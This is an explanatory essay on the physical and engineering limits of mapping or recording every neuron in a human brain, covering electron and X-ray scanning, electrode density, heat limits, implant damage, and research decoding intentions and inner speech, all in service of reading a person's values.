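At the higher speed, one microscope would take about 190,000 years to scan a human brain. Finishing in ten years would take 19,000 microscopes at that speed, or 38,000 at the lower one. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number at about 30,000. An advanced microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and only a handful of places have several of the fast ones. Twenty microscopes could scan a mouse brain in about four years.

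Checking the results could take even more work. Reviewers of the human sample spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, 80 billion neurons would take 280 billion hours, or 140 million people working full time for a year. The real figure might be lower because most of those neurons are in the cerebellum, where many cells are small and probably quicker to check. Software is also improving quickly. A system called PATHFINDER reportedly increased the speed of checking 84-fold, which would reduce the total to under two million working years if the same gain held for a whole human brain.

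The total cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8 trillion. This is a poor forecast, because human neurons are harder to trace and prices are still falling, but the cost would have to fall perhaps a thousandfold before anyone seriously considered the project.

Coarser scans are feasible. A group of X-ray facilities in Asia and the Pacific plans to map a human brain at 300 nanometres, and has scanned at one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, a single machine could cover the whole brain in just over two years. The map would show where cells are and where long fibres go, but not reliably show individual synapses. If the workshop participants were right about how detailed a scan of an individual's brain must be, the map would miss most of what makes the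 dieter's values different from other people's.

### Why X-rays and electrons can't do this to a living person

Electron beams don't penetrate far enough to image a whole human brain. Electrons scatter repeatedly as they pass through tissue, which blurs the image, so one kind of three-dimensional electron imaging uses frozen samples only 0.3 to 0.6 micrometres thick. A human brain is about 140 millimetres wide.

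X-rays can pass through a head, but the dose rises very steeply as the details get smaller. Howells, Beetz and colleagues, in *An assessment of the resolution limitation due to radiation-damage*, work out how steeply for a method that reconstructs images from scattered X-rays. Suppose the smallest detail to be seen has width *d*, and *N* X-rays arrive per unit of area. About *Nd*² of them hit the detail. Its contrast with its surroundings, *C*, is proportional to *d*, because a thinner object affects the beam less. By a common rule, a detail is reliably visible if its signal is at least five times the random noise, which requires

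*Nd*² > 25/*C*²

Since *C* is proportional to *d*, the necessary *N* is proportional to 1/*d*⁴, and so is the dose. Making the image ten times sharper takes 10,000 times the dose. Imaging in three dimensions doesn't raise the dose further, because the same total dose can be divided among the views from different angles.

Howells and colleagues found roughly this fourth-power law in most of their tests on yeast cells, though the power was as low as 3.1 in some of their data. They also collected evidence on how much radiation frozen samples can take before the details blur, which is roughly 10⁸ gray (joules per kilogram) for each nanometre of resolution. A sample imaged at 10 nanometres can therefore take about 10⁹ gray, which is also about the dose the image needs. At any finer resolution, the radiation would destroy the details before the image was complete.

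A dose of 4 or 5 gray to the whole body kills about half of people without medical treatment. The dose for a 10-nanometre image is some 200 million times higher, enough energy to boil away all the water in the brain about 400 times over. Doctors typically give brain tumours about 60 gray, in small doses over several weeks, but the imaging dose is still more than 10 million times higher. Frozen cells can be imaged at this dose because they only have to keep their shape.

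By the same law, cutting the dose 200-million-fold to a survivable level makes the image coarser by the fourth root of that number, about 119. The smallest visible detail would then be about 1.2 micrometres across, which is too coarse to show a synapse 0.2 to 0.8 micrometres wide. Even 1.2 micrometres is too optimistic, because the calculation is for tiny samples that absorb little of the beam, whereas a head absorbs and scatters much of it. The calculation also ignores movement, and a living brain pulses with every heartbeat.

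Better X-ray sources wouldn't solve this problem, because the dose depends on how many X-rays must hit each detail. Some methods of measuring a living brain avoid it by using light, sound or electrodes instead of ionising radiation. But for now, a synapse-by-synapse map of a whole human brain would have to come from someone who had died.

### What a preserved brain no longer shows

Fixation stops all activity and removes the differences in electric charge across cell membranes. A scan of the dieter's preserved brain would probably miss the intention to reach for the cake but might well capture the wish to lose weight. Preservation is therefore a smaller problem for reading values than for reading what someone is about to do.

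An electron microscope scan also shows that two neurons are connected but reveals little about which neurotransmitter passes between them, which receptors pick it up or which ion channels each neuron has. These help determine how strong a connection is and how easily a neuron fires. Suppose one group of neurons promotes eating when the dieter sees cake, and another suppresses it. An interpreter who knew the complete wiring but not the connection strengths might be unable to tell which group usually has the stronger effect. Preservation with aldehydes should keep the proteins in place, so technicians could in principle label them. So far they have labeled about 20 kinds of protein at this level of detail, and only in small samples.

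Researchers can sometimes fill such gaps with averages from other brains. If all neurons of a certain type behave nearly the same way, measuring a few in the laboratory would be enough. This should work better for values that people share than for those that set one person apart, if the distinctive values depend on how that person's neurons differ from the average.

### What would settle which level is enough

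Realistic behaviour alone wouldn't show that an emulation is real. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. A real emulation would find the memory or report that it wasn't there. A convincing test therefore has to involve something one individual learned that an interpreter couldn't guess from other members of the species.

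*C. elegans* can learn to approach a smell it associates with food and avoid one it associates with harm. Researchers could train some worms to approach a smell and others to avoid it, preserve them all, and scan them in as much detail as possible. Interpreters would learn the difference from a set of labelled scans, then try to sort the remaining, unlabelled ones. The researchers could repeat the test with the proteins removed from the data, then with the sizes of the synapses removed as well, leaving only the connections. The point at which the interpreters began to fail would show roughly which level of detail carried the preference. The researchers would need many worms, because 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

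If the interpreters could sort the worms from connections alone, then this preference can be read without molecular detail. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the information might be missing from the scan or present in a form they didn't know how to read, as with the hashed brain images. An emulation would help separate these explanations. If the emulated worm approached the right smell, the scan must have contained the preference, even if nobody could say where. Researchers could then simplify the emulation one feature at a time to see when the preference disappeared.

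Liking a smell is much simpler than having values. A harder test would train animals to tolerate different amounts of something unpleasant to get food, then ask interpreters to infer each animal's tolerance from its scan. This is closer to what a scan of the dieter would have to reveal, since the dieter's view of the drug depends on how much each thing matters as well as which things matter. The researchers would have to record each animal's choices before preserving it, since it couldn't be tested afterward, and keep those records from the interpreters.

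## Whether every neuron in a living brain could be recorded

Researchers can't question a preserved brain. If they could record every neuron in a living one, they could ask the dieter about the weight-loss drug and record the brain's activity as the dieter decided how to answer. They might see whether the dieter was already inclined toward one answer before the question, and the dieter could then dispute the result.

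Nobody can record every neuron in a living person's brain, or even in a mouse's. In 2013, Marblestone and colleagues examined whether physics would allow it in a mouse. A mouse brain has about 75 million neurons, fills 420 cubic millimetres and weighs half a gram. They called their assumptions and conclusions first approximations, and expected to learn as much from where their reasoning failed as from where it held.

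### What a recorder must do, and what it must not

Marblestone and colleagues assume that a recorder samples each neuron 1,000 times a second, which is fast enough to catch single spikes in very busy neurons. If each sample is one bit, for spike or no spike, a mouse brain produces 7.5 × 10⁷ × 1,000 = 7.5 × 10¹⁰ bits a second, which they round up to 100 gigabits. This is a minimum, because telling spikes from noise would more realistically take about ten bits per sample and 10,000 samples a second. But most neurons are silent most of the time, and software can compress silence. If *p* is the chance that a neuron spikes in a given millisecond, the information in that millisecond is, in bits,

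*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For a neuron that spikes five times a second, *p* is 0.005 and *H* is about 0.045, so compression can reduce the data from 1,000 bits a second to about 45. At 500 spikes a second, *p* is 0.5 and *H* is 1, so compression saves nothing.

The recorder must also avoid overheating the brain. Brain tissue can stay about 2 °C warmer than usual for hours without severe damage. At that temperature, blood flow would carry away roughly 40 milliwatts of added heat from a mouse brain, which itself runs on about 15 milliwatts. The brain takes two or three minutes to warm that much, so a shorter experiment could use more power. The estimate ignores heat that escapes through the brain's surface, so the true power limit may be higher.

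Finally, Marblestone and colleagues limit the equipment to 1% of the brain's volume, which they call a first guess. Experimenters had put 96 electrodes into a rat's brain and 704 into a monkey's without obvious loss of function, but those electrodes displaced less than 0.1% of the rat's brain tissue and less than 0.01% of the monkey's.

### Electrodes

An electrode right beside a neuron picks up a spike as a change of 0.1 to 1 millivolt. With distance *r* the signal shrinks roughly as e^(−*r*/*r*₀), where *r*₀ is about 28 micrometres. The electrode also picks up noise of at least 10 to 20 microvolts. Part of this is thermal noise, from the random motion of charges in any conductor that isn't at absolute zero, and the rest comes mostly from other neurons. Even the strongest signals are at most about 100 times the noise, so a spike sinks into it at a distance of

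*r*₀ ln 100 ≈ 28 × 4.6 ≈ 130 micrometres

The electrode's reach grows logarithmically as its noise falls, so making it ten times quieter would extend its reach only to about 190 micrometres. Experiments agree fairly well with the estimate. In one, researchers detected few neurons beyond 100 micrometres and none beyond 160.

About 130,000 electrodes would put every neuron in a mouse brain within reach of at least one. But each electrode would pick up spikes from some 800 neurons, and software would have to work out which spike came from which. A theorem of Claude Shannon's limits how well any software could do this. A channel with bandwidth *B*, signal power *S* and noise power *N* can carry at most

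*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

bits a second. For the 400 or so neurons in the outer part of an electrode's range, *B* is 10,000 hertz and *S*/*N* about 16, which gives roughly 40,000 bits a second. Reporting on 400 neurons at 1,000 bits a second each would take 400,000. Perfect compression would bring that down to about 20,000, which would just fit. But neurons don't send perfectly compressed messages, and many of their spikes look alike.

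Marblestone and colleagues therefore suggest 100 neurons per electrode as a rough practical ceiling. Since about one neuron in a hundred is in the middle of a spike at any moment, software with more than 100 to separate would constantly have to untangle overlapping spikes. Simulations in 2013 suggested that existing software might manage five to ten. The number of electrodes depends heavily on which figure is right:

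| Neurons that software can separate per electrode | Electrodes for a mouse brain |
|---|---|
| All those within reach | about 130,000 |
| 100 | 750,000 |
| 10 | 7.5 million |

Placing electrodes closer together makes it easier to tell which neuron produced a spike, because several electrodes detect the same spike. Cybulski, Glaser and colleagues (2014) calculate in *Spatial Information in Large-Scale Neural Recordings* how precisely sensors must locate a spike to assign it to the right cell. If neighbouring neurons are a distance δ apart, the error in the estimated position should have a standard deviation below δ/4. Mouse neurons are about 22 micrometres apart, so the standard deviation should be below 5.5 micrometres. A single electrode can't locate a spike this precisely from its signal strength, because a strong spike far away looks much like a weak one nearby.

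Each electrode also needs a wire to the surface. In a mouse, the wires would average about 4 millimetres long, and 7.5 million of them would fit into 1% of the brain if each had a radius of no more than 200 nanometres. Factories can already make structures that thin, so Marblestone and colleagues thought volume was unlikely to prevent anyone from recording a whole mouse brain with electrodes. They had fewer answers about how to insert the wires. One idea was to thread them through the capillaries, which are about 8 micrometres wide on average, but blocking too many capillaries would cause a stroke.

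### Light

Biologists can genetically alter neurons so that each makes a protein that glows more brightly when the neuron is active. A microscope can then record many neurons at once without touching them. The proteins available in 2013 were too slow to separate individual spikes when a neuron fired more than 50 to 100 times a second, though better ones were being developed.

Scattering is the harder problem. Visible and near-infrared light travels an average of only 25 to 200 micrometres through brain tissue before it scatters. Visible light no longer gives a clear image beyond a depth of a few hundred micrometres. Certain infrared wavelengths reach 1 or 2 millimetres, which is deep enough to cover the cortex of a mouse but not most of a human brain.

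Two-photon microscopy gets around part of this. The glowing protein responds only if two infrared photons hit it at almost the same moment, which happens only where the laser is focused. Any light that comes out must therefore have started at that point, however much it scattered on the way. But each pulse delivers about 0.1 nanojoules, and every neuron needs at least one pulse per sample. Rounding up to 10⁸ neurons gives

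10⁸ × 1,000 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules = 10 watts

This is 250 times the heat limit. Much brighter markers, such as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals), might reduce the power to around 100 milliwatts, which is still too much for a long recording. The microscope would also have to move faster. If it took a tenth of a microsecond to aim at each neuron, one pass over the brain would last ten seconds instead of the required thousandth of a second.

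Neurons that made their own light, as fireflies do, would need no laser. The whole brain would produce only about 100 microwatts of light, but making it would take roughly a fifth of the chemical energy that each neuron can produce, which is taxing but possibly survivable. Researchers could also put optical fibres inside the brain, so that no neuron was more than a few scattering lengths from a detector. In a person, nearly all these methods would require altering the genes of almost every neuron, which is far beyond what the viruses used to deliver genes can do so far.

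### Magnetic resonance and ultrasound

MRI needs no surgery and no genes, but the blood signal that fMRI uses blurs neural activity over about a millimetre. Suppose chemists found a substance that changed the MRI signal directly whenever a neuron fired. The scanner would still be measuring water, and water molecules wander. In a time *T* they move a typical distance of

√(6*DT*), where *D* is about 2,300 square micrometres a second

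Water in the brain diffuses about 37 micrometres in a tenth of a second, which is further than the distance from one neuron to the next. A faster scan would give the water less time to move, but it would also produce much less signal, because the protons' spins take between a tenth of a second and a second to recover after each pulse. Water-based MRI is therefore limited to a resolution of about 40 micrometres and a tenth of a second, which is roughly 100 times too slow to record spikes.

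Brain tissue weakens ultrasound more at the higher frequencies needed for finer resolution. Resolving a single cell takes a frequency of about 100 megahertz, and at that frequency a centimetre of brain tissue reduces the power of the sound 100,000-fold. Bone weakens it much more. At 10 megahertz, about a third of the power remains after each centimetre of brain tissue, but the wavelength is 150 micrometres, which is too long to pick out one neuron. Ultrasound at this frequency could still send data out of the brain from devices inside it that record the neurons.

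### A record written in DNA

Another proposal is to have each neuron record its own activity in DNA. Biologists would give the neuron an enzyme that copies a known strand of DNA and makes more copying errors when the neuron is active. They would later sequence the copies and infer from the position of the errors when the neuron had fired. Because each neuron would hold its own record, researchers would not have to work out which signal came from which cell. The method would also need no wires and give off little heat.

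Some enzymes get ahead and others fall behind, though, so even 10,000 copies per neuron wouldn't give a precision of 10 milliseconds for more than a few seconds unless something synchronized them. The DNA they make would also accumulate quickly. With 10,000 enzymes each adding 1,000 letters a second, a neuron would produce as much DNA as its entire genome in five minutes.

Researchers would collect the DNA after the experiment, probably from preserved tissue. The method would therefore suit someone who already planned to scan a brain after death, and it could add a record of a few minutes of activity to the map of the wiring. A researcher could ask about the drug during those minutes. When Marblestone and colleagues wrote, nobody had made such a recorder work in neurons.

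### Chips and nanorobots

Yudkowsky imagined a harmless scan using nanotechnology, and Aaronson imagined swarms of tiny robots unhindered by practical difficulties. Such a robot would have to detect spikes, obtain power and transmit its data, and physicists can estimate the resources each task would require.

Chip size may not be the main difficulty. By 2013, engineers had made working radio tags 50 micrometres across. Certain white blood cells can swallow objects at least 20 micrometres wide, so they might be able to carry small enough chips into the brain.

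To detect a spike, a chip has to amplify a signal of 10 to 100 microvolts to about a volt, which is enough to switch a transistor. The amplifier adds thermal noise, and halving that noise takes four times the current. Keeping the noise to 10 microvolts takes at least 60 nanowatts per channel, whether or not any neuron is firing. With ten neurons per channel, a mouse brain needs 7.5 million channels, which together use about half a watt, more than ten times the heat limit. Real amplifiers draw six to ten times more current than this minimum requires.

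Getting power to something so small is also difficult. A copper loop 10 micrometres across, in a strong magnetic field that reverses 1,000 times a second, collects about 15 femtowatts, while a simple radio tag uses 10 microwatts, nearly a billion times as much. Powering a cell-sized version of such a tag with light would take about 300 times the intensity of full sunlight. A chip could instead burn glucose from the blood, as the brain does, but existing fuel cells would have to improve at least 10,000-fold. Ultrasound looks more promising, since some crystals can convert more than 30% of a vibration's energy into electricity.

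The chips would also have to send their recordings out of the brain. Radio transmitters interfere with one another unless they are about a wavelength apart, and at 10 gigahertz the wavelength is 3 centimetres, several times the width of a mouse's brain. At best a handful of transmitters could work independently, so millions of chips would effectively have to share a single channel. Sending 100 gigabits a second through one channel takes either more than 100 milliwatts or a bandwidth of several gigahertz, and tissue absorbs radio waves more strongly at the frequencies that offer so much bandwidth. *Wired to Think*, UC San Diego's account of a later study of the same problem, reports that the researchers set aside a dense array of "nanoradios" because it was physically unfeasible.

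That argument applies only to nanorobots that transmit by radio. Ultrasound at 10 megahertz has a wavelength of 150 micrometres, so many devices could transmit at once. Infrared light could also work, because scattering sends light from different places along different random paths to the detectors, which lets a computer tell the signals apart. A chip could also store its data for later collection. A piece of 2013 flash memory a tenth of a millimetre on a side held about 34 million bits, enough for nearly six minutes of uncompressed spikes from 100 neurons.

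### Scaling up to a person

The same calculation for a human brain is simple arithmetic, though it is even rougher than the mouse version. At one bit per neuron per millisecond, 8 × 10¹⁰ neurons produce

8 × 10¹⁰ × 1,000 = 8 × 10¹³ bits a second

That is 10 terabytes a second. At that rate, a recording would have to run for nearly four years to produce as much data as a single 10-nanometre scan of a preserved brain.

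Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy that handling this data must use. According to a principle of Rolf Landauer's, erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Erasing 8 × 10¹³ bits a second would therefore release at least 0.24 microwatts. Scaling the mouse's heat limit by weight gives roughly 96 watts for a person. This is surely too high, since a resting human body gives off only about 100 watts in total and would have to shed nearly twice that. But even if the brain could take only one extra watt, that would be about four million times Landauer's minimum, so the minimum makes no practical difference.

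Actual electronics use far more power. If each channel covered ten neurons, recording a human brain would take 8 billion amplifiers, which would use 480 watts at 60 nanowatts each. The overhead of real amplifiers would raise the total to between 3 and 5 kilowatts, more than an electric kettle uses. Chips as efficient as the radio tags of 2013 would use about 6 kilowatts.

The gap has several causes. Landauer's principle covers only the energy a device needs to erase a bit it already holds, not the power it needs to distinguish a faint signal from noise. A transistor circuit in 2013 also used 100,000 to a million times Landauer's minimum on each switch, mostly to charge its wires to about a volt. This energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so transistors that worked at a millivolt would use a millionth as much. Ordinary silicon transistors can't work at nearly so low a voltage,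 because they would leak too much current when off, so lowering the voltage would cut energy use by a factor of ten at most. A chip may also switch transistors a thousand times to store, compress and send one useful bit.

### Getting the electrodes in

Six years after this analysis, Kleinfeld, Luan and colleagues (2019) were more hopeful. In *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron*, they argued that it should be possible to make rigid electrodes that record from essentially every neuron in the cortex at the same time, taking into account noise, heat, the mechanical strength of existing materials and the space between cells. Each shank in their design is a microscopically thin diamond needle covered in layers of wiring, insulation and electrical shielding, with the electrodes on the outside.

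UC San Diego describes the result as applying to all, or a large majority, of the neurons in the cortex of rodents and small primates, which is far less than a whole human brain. Much of what makes a dieter hungry happens below the cortex, and a needle has to be stiffer to go deeper. The force needed to buckle a thin needle falls with the square of its length, so a 4-centimetre needle buckles under 1/400 of the force that an otherwise identical 2-millimetre one can bear.

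Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, doubt that such needles would work even in a mouse. They consider one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which contains 92,000 neurons, and keep the 1% limit on volume. If software could separate 100 neurons per electrode, 59 shanks with 920 electrodes in total would be enough, and each shank could be about 15 micrometres thick. But recent probes separate at most about three neurons per electrode. At that rate, the same cube would need over 30,000 electrodes on 608 shanks, none thicker than 4.6 micrometres.

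A shank needs a diameter of about 5 micrometres to enter the cortex without buckling. That is only slightly more than the allowance of 4.6, so the two groups hardly disagree on size alone. But the allowance has to cover the tissue a shank damages as well as the shank itself. With the rigid probes now in use, most neurons up to 100 micrometres away die as scar tissue forms. Thinner shanks do much less harm, but stiffness depends on the fourth power of thickness, so a shank half as thick is one-sixteenth as stiff. Surgeons can attach a soft thread to a stiff needle, push both in and pull the needle out, but the needle still damages the tissue. Capillaries are so dense that no straight path through the tissue misses all of them.

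Kaszás and colleagues compare implants by the number of neurons destroyed for each neuron recorded, which they call the butcher number. It is roughly 190 to 290 for the electrode arrays that paralysed patients use to control computers, and between 6 and 9 for the thinner probes that surgeons have used briefly during operations. The lowest in their survey is about 1.5, from a probe inserted with a diamond needle.

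A butcher number also limits how much of a brain anyone could record, because an implant can't record neurons it has killed. If the number is *b*, the largest recordable fraction of neurons is 1/(1 + *b*). At 1.5, that fraction is 40%, and recording that many neurons would kill the other 60%. Kaszás and colleagues want a number below 0.05, which would allow about 95% to be recorded.

They conclude that any ready-made probe pushed into the brain faces a fundamental physical limit. Their evidence is stronger for existing probes than for the diamond array, which nobody has built. They admit that it is hard to extrapolate to thousands of thin shanks from most studies of tissue damage, which used either a few thin shanks or much thicker ones. Still, sixteen carbon fibres, each 7 micrometres thick, left visible scarring in one experiment, and a full recording would need hundreds of shanks in every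 cubic millimetre.

Another proposal is to grow the recorder inside the brain. Chemists might form fine conducting fibres within the tissue, or biologists might implant engineered neurons that extend fibres to the target cells and carry their signals to the surface. When researchers implanted tubes of such neurons in rodents, the neurons survived and sent fibres into the surrounding tissue. So far nobody can control which cells the fibres connect to, and Kaszás and colleagues expect that control to take decades to achieve. The added neurons might also affect the thoughts they were supposed to record.

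### The largest recordings so far

In 2013, electrodes could record about 250 neurons at once with millisecond timing. In the largest studies that Kaszás and colleagues list, researchers recorded about 1,400 neurons in an animal. One group packed 1,024 electrodes into about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and isolated 987 neurons, perhaps 5 to 10% of the active ones there. Inserting the electrodes destroyed at least 4% of the tissue.

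The most neurons recorded at once in a person is about 200, or one in every 400 million in the brain. That recording used a single probe during surgery. Long-term implants in paralysed patients record about 100.

Recording with light covers many more neurons but is too slow to capture the timing of their activity. By 2013, microscopists could record about 100,000 neurons roughly once a second in a young zebrafish, which is transparent. The review *Multiregion neuronal activity* reports that light beads microscopy might record up to a million neurons about twice a second. This would be over 1% of the neurons in a mouse brain, at a five-hundredth of the necessary speed.

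Outside a living brain, electronics can handle far more channels. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* reports recording spikes from a piece of mouse retina on 34,187 electrodes at once. The retina is a thin sheet that can lie on a flat grid of electrodes, so nothing had to be inserted into it.

Newer probes mostly improve how well researchers can tell neurons apart. The Neuropixels probe, a widely used silicon needle, has 960 recording sites on a shank 10 millimetres long. *Ultra high density Neuropixels probes improve detection and identification in neuronal recordings* (Ye, Shelton and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with sites 6 micrometres apart. It picks up very localised signals, including those from axons, and makes three types of cortical neuron easier to recognise. An earlier account of the same probe, *Ultra-high density electrodes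 improve detection, yield, and cell type specificity*, reports a roughly threefold increase in the number of visually responsive neurons recorded from mouse visual cortex. Adding sites doesn't always add neurons in proportion, though. In another recent study, a probe with 1,024 sites recorded about 260 neurons on average.

The number of recording sites has grown a great deal since 2013, but the number of neurons recorded has grown more slowly. An electrode's range is still little more than 100 micrometres, and software still separates one to three neurons per electrode instead of the ten that looked possible then. The limit on the volume of wires has turned out to be stricter than it seemed, because Marblestone and colleagues counted the space wires take up once in place, whereas the damage comes largely from inserting them.

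They also noted that the number of neurons that electrodes could record had doubled every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, it would take about 110 years to go from 1,400 neurons to all 75 million in a mouse, and about 200 years to go from 200 neurons to all 80 billion in a person. These figures show the size of the gap but aren't a forecast, because a new method could break the trend.

Reading someone's values might not require recording every neuron. The neuroscientists surveyed about preserved brains thought an emulation was more likely to succeed if researchers had also recorded some of the animal's cells while it was alive. Similarly, a few thousand recordings from the dieter might provide much of the information that a later scan of the wiring would miss.

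### Laws of nature and problems of engineering

Better technology can't remove the physical limits set by thermal noise, Shannon's theorem, the diffusion of water and Landauer's principle, but each limit applies to a particular way of recording. Shannon's theorem limits how much information one electrode can carry, but engineers can use more electrodes. Diffusion prevents MRI from resolving neurons using the signal from the water in them, but signals from atoms that moved around less would blur less. Engineers can also reduce thermal noise, though not eliminate it, by lowering an electrode's resistance.

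Other limits come from the properties of living tissue. Most of the power a recorder uses inside the brain must end up as heat, but how much heat is safe depends on blood flow, and doctors could raise the limit by cooling the blood. Tissue also scatters light, but physicists can measure the scattering and shape a beam to focus despite it. In a living brain the scattering pattern keeps changing, so they would have to repeat the measurement continually, perhaps faster than the microscope takes its images.

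The laws of mechanics limit how thin a needle can be before it buckles, but only if it is pushed in from one end. A wire too thin to push can still be pulled, and Marblestone and colleagues wondered whether living cells could pull wires into place. Chips' power use is an engineering problem with a huge amount of room for improvement. The least certain limit is the 1% allowance for volume, which is not based on a physical law or a measurement. To measure it, someone would have to put more and more fine wire into animals' brains and see when the animals stopped behaving normally.

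## What has been decoded so far: words, images and intentions

Researchers have used only a few hundred electrodes to decode sentences that paralysed people imagined saying, and sensors outside the skull to decode sentences that healthy people typed. They have also predicted simple choices from fMRI scans, though much less reliably. How impressive each result is depends on how the researchers tested the decoder and how accurate guessing would have been.

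### Training, testing and chance

To tell from a scan whether someone is about to add or subtract, a researcher needs many recordings of that person preparing to do each. Suppose there are 200. In tenfold cross-validation, the researcher splits them into ten groups of 20, trains a decoder on nine groups, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every group has been tested once. The decoder's accuracy is the share of test recordings it labels correctly.

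The chance level is the accuracy a decoder would reach with no information from the brain. With *k* equally common labels it is 1/*k*, so 50% for two tasks and 14.3% for seven words. It rises if one label is more common. If someone adds in 60% of trials and subtracts in the rest, a decoder that always predicts "add" is right 60% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracies for the individual labels. The always-"add" decoder gets every addition right and every subtraction wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

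A decoder that only guesses between two options can also score above 50% by luck. Over *n* trials, its accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25/*n*). For 200 trials that is 3.5 percentage points, so guessing would be unlikely to produce 60% accuracy. For 20 trials it is 11 points, so 60% would be almost no evidence of decoding.

A test can also be too easy. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, notes that one way of dividing recordings lets the same sentences appear in both the training and test data, so the decoder may only have to recognise a sentence it was trained on. Holding back an entire story from training is a harder test, because the decoder has to recover new content.

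### Hidden intentions

In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (2007), Haynes, Sakai and colleagues asked eight people in an fMRI scanner to choose secretly whether to add or subtract two numbers, which appeared 2.7 to 10.8 seconds later. Four possible answers followed, including the correct sum and the correct difference, so the answer a person picked revealed the choice. The answers appeared in random positions, so nobody could prepare a finger movement during the delay, and a decoder couldn't succeed by detecting one.

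The researchers moved a small imaginary sphere through the brain images and trained a separate decoder on the voxels inside it at each position. Accuracy was highest, at 71%, in the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead). This figure may be slightly too high because it is the best result from many positions. Overall activity at that position was about the same for both tasks, so the decoder must have relied on the spatial pattern of activity.

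A choice between two equally likely tasks contains one bit of information. If a decoder is right with probability *a* whichever task the person chose, each reading supplies

1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*) bits

An accuracy of 71% provides about 0.13 bits of information, roughly an eighth of the one bit needed to identify the intention with certainty. Haynes told Live Science that the research could not lead to a general mind-reading device, because researchers first have to observe people thinking particular kinds of thoughts.

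In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, Haynes and others looked for signs of a choice before the person was aware of making it. According to the review *Free Will and Neuroscience*, people in a scanner pressed a button with the left or right index finger whenever they liked. They then reported when they had decided by recalling which letter was on a screen at that moment. The letter changed every half second. Psychiatric News reported that brain activity predicted the choice up to seven seconds before the person acted.

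The predictions were only modestly accurate. *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) reports 60% accuracy up to four seconds before awareness in a later version that used adding and subtracting, and describes the accuracy for left and right presses as similar. By the formula above, 60% accuracy gives about 0.03 bits.

Lages and colleagues also suggested that the decoder might have picked up the sequence of choices. People who try to choose at random tend to leave patterns, such as switching too often. If a person switches with probability *s*, and a decoder detects the *previous* choice with probability *r* and bets on a switch, it predicts the next choice with accuracy

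*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)

With *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.67, this comes to 60%, even if the brain holds no trace yet of the next choice. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, replied that their signals predict the coming choice better than the last one, whereas a leftover trace should predict the last one better. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, had already repeated the button experiment with a more powerful scanner. Several of the same researchers ran it, so it was not an independent check.

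Balanced accuracy removes the effect of a simple preference for one button. But the early activity might still be a slight leaning that the person could overrule, which wouldn't yet be an intention in the sense of a commitment.

The activity could also be random drift. Suppose a person with no reason to press at any particular moment presses when drifting activity in some brain area crosses a threshold. Researchers who line up their recordings at each press and average the activity before it will always find a rise, because they have selected moments when activity was high. The rise wouldn't show that the person had decided earlier. But drift explains when someone presses better than it explains which button they press. To produce the 60%, the drift would have to differ between left and right presses, and that difference would be a real, if weak, predictor of the choice.

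Electrodes give better timing. *Implicit mechanisms of intention* (2022) studied single neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain that helps plan movements such as reaching. Caltech's *New Insights into the Neuroscience Behind Conscious Awareness of Choice* reports activity there before a participant was conscious of intending to press a key. The researchers interpret this early activity as part of a process that turns the goals of a task into suitable movements. If so, the participant had consciously taken on the goal when she agreed to the task, and only the detailed timing was outside her awareness.

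*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, a 2025 study of movements made through a brain–machine interface, found responses in motor cortex that coincided with the moment people felt an intention begin. It also cites earlier recordings in which neurons in frontal areas fired up to about 1.5 seconds before people felt an intention, and studies that dispute how to interpret such signals. Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions*, recorded from two paralysed people and found that part of the parietal cortex uses a shared code for actions a person intends and actions the person watches. A decoder there might therefore confuse a dieter about to take some cake with one watching another guest take it, although the area seems to filter observed actions by relevance.

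Another fMRI study, *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions*, tested whether a decoder still works when circumstances change. The decoder could recognise an intention when people had a different reason for it, but not when they were in a different context. A decoder trained in a laboratory kitchen might therefore fail at a birthday party. Success across reasons makes intentions easier to decode, but it may also limit what a decoded intention reveals about values. If the pattern for skipping dinner looks much the same whether someone wants to lose weight or save money, decoding the intention doesn't reveal the reason for it.

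### Speech that nobody hears

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded brain activity from four people who could not speak clearly, or at all, because of a stroke or ALS. Each had two to six small electrode arrays in the motor cortex, which controls movement. The first test used seven short words, so random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. One participant's decoder correctly identified 72.6% of the words she imagined saying, compared with 97.9% of the words she tried to say aloud.

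Three of the participants then imagined saying whole sentences that they had seen on a screen, while a computer decoded them in real time. The standard measure for sentences is the word error rate:

WER = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words in the true sentence

With a vocabulary of 50 words, the rates were 14, 24 and 33%. With 125,000 words and two participants, they ranged from 26 to 54%.

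Imagined words produced much the same pattern of activity as attempted ones, only weaker, so a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode some inner speech. Training on attempted speech therefore helps with the problem of labelling private thoughts.

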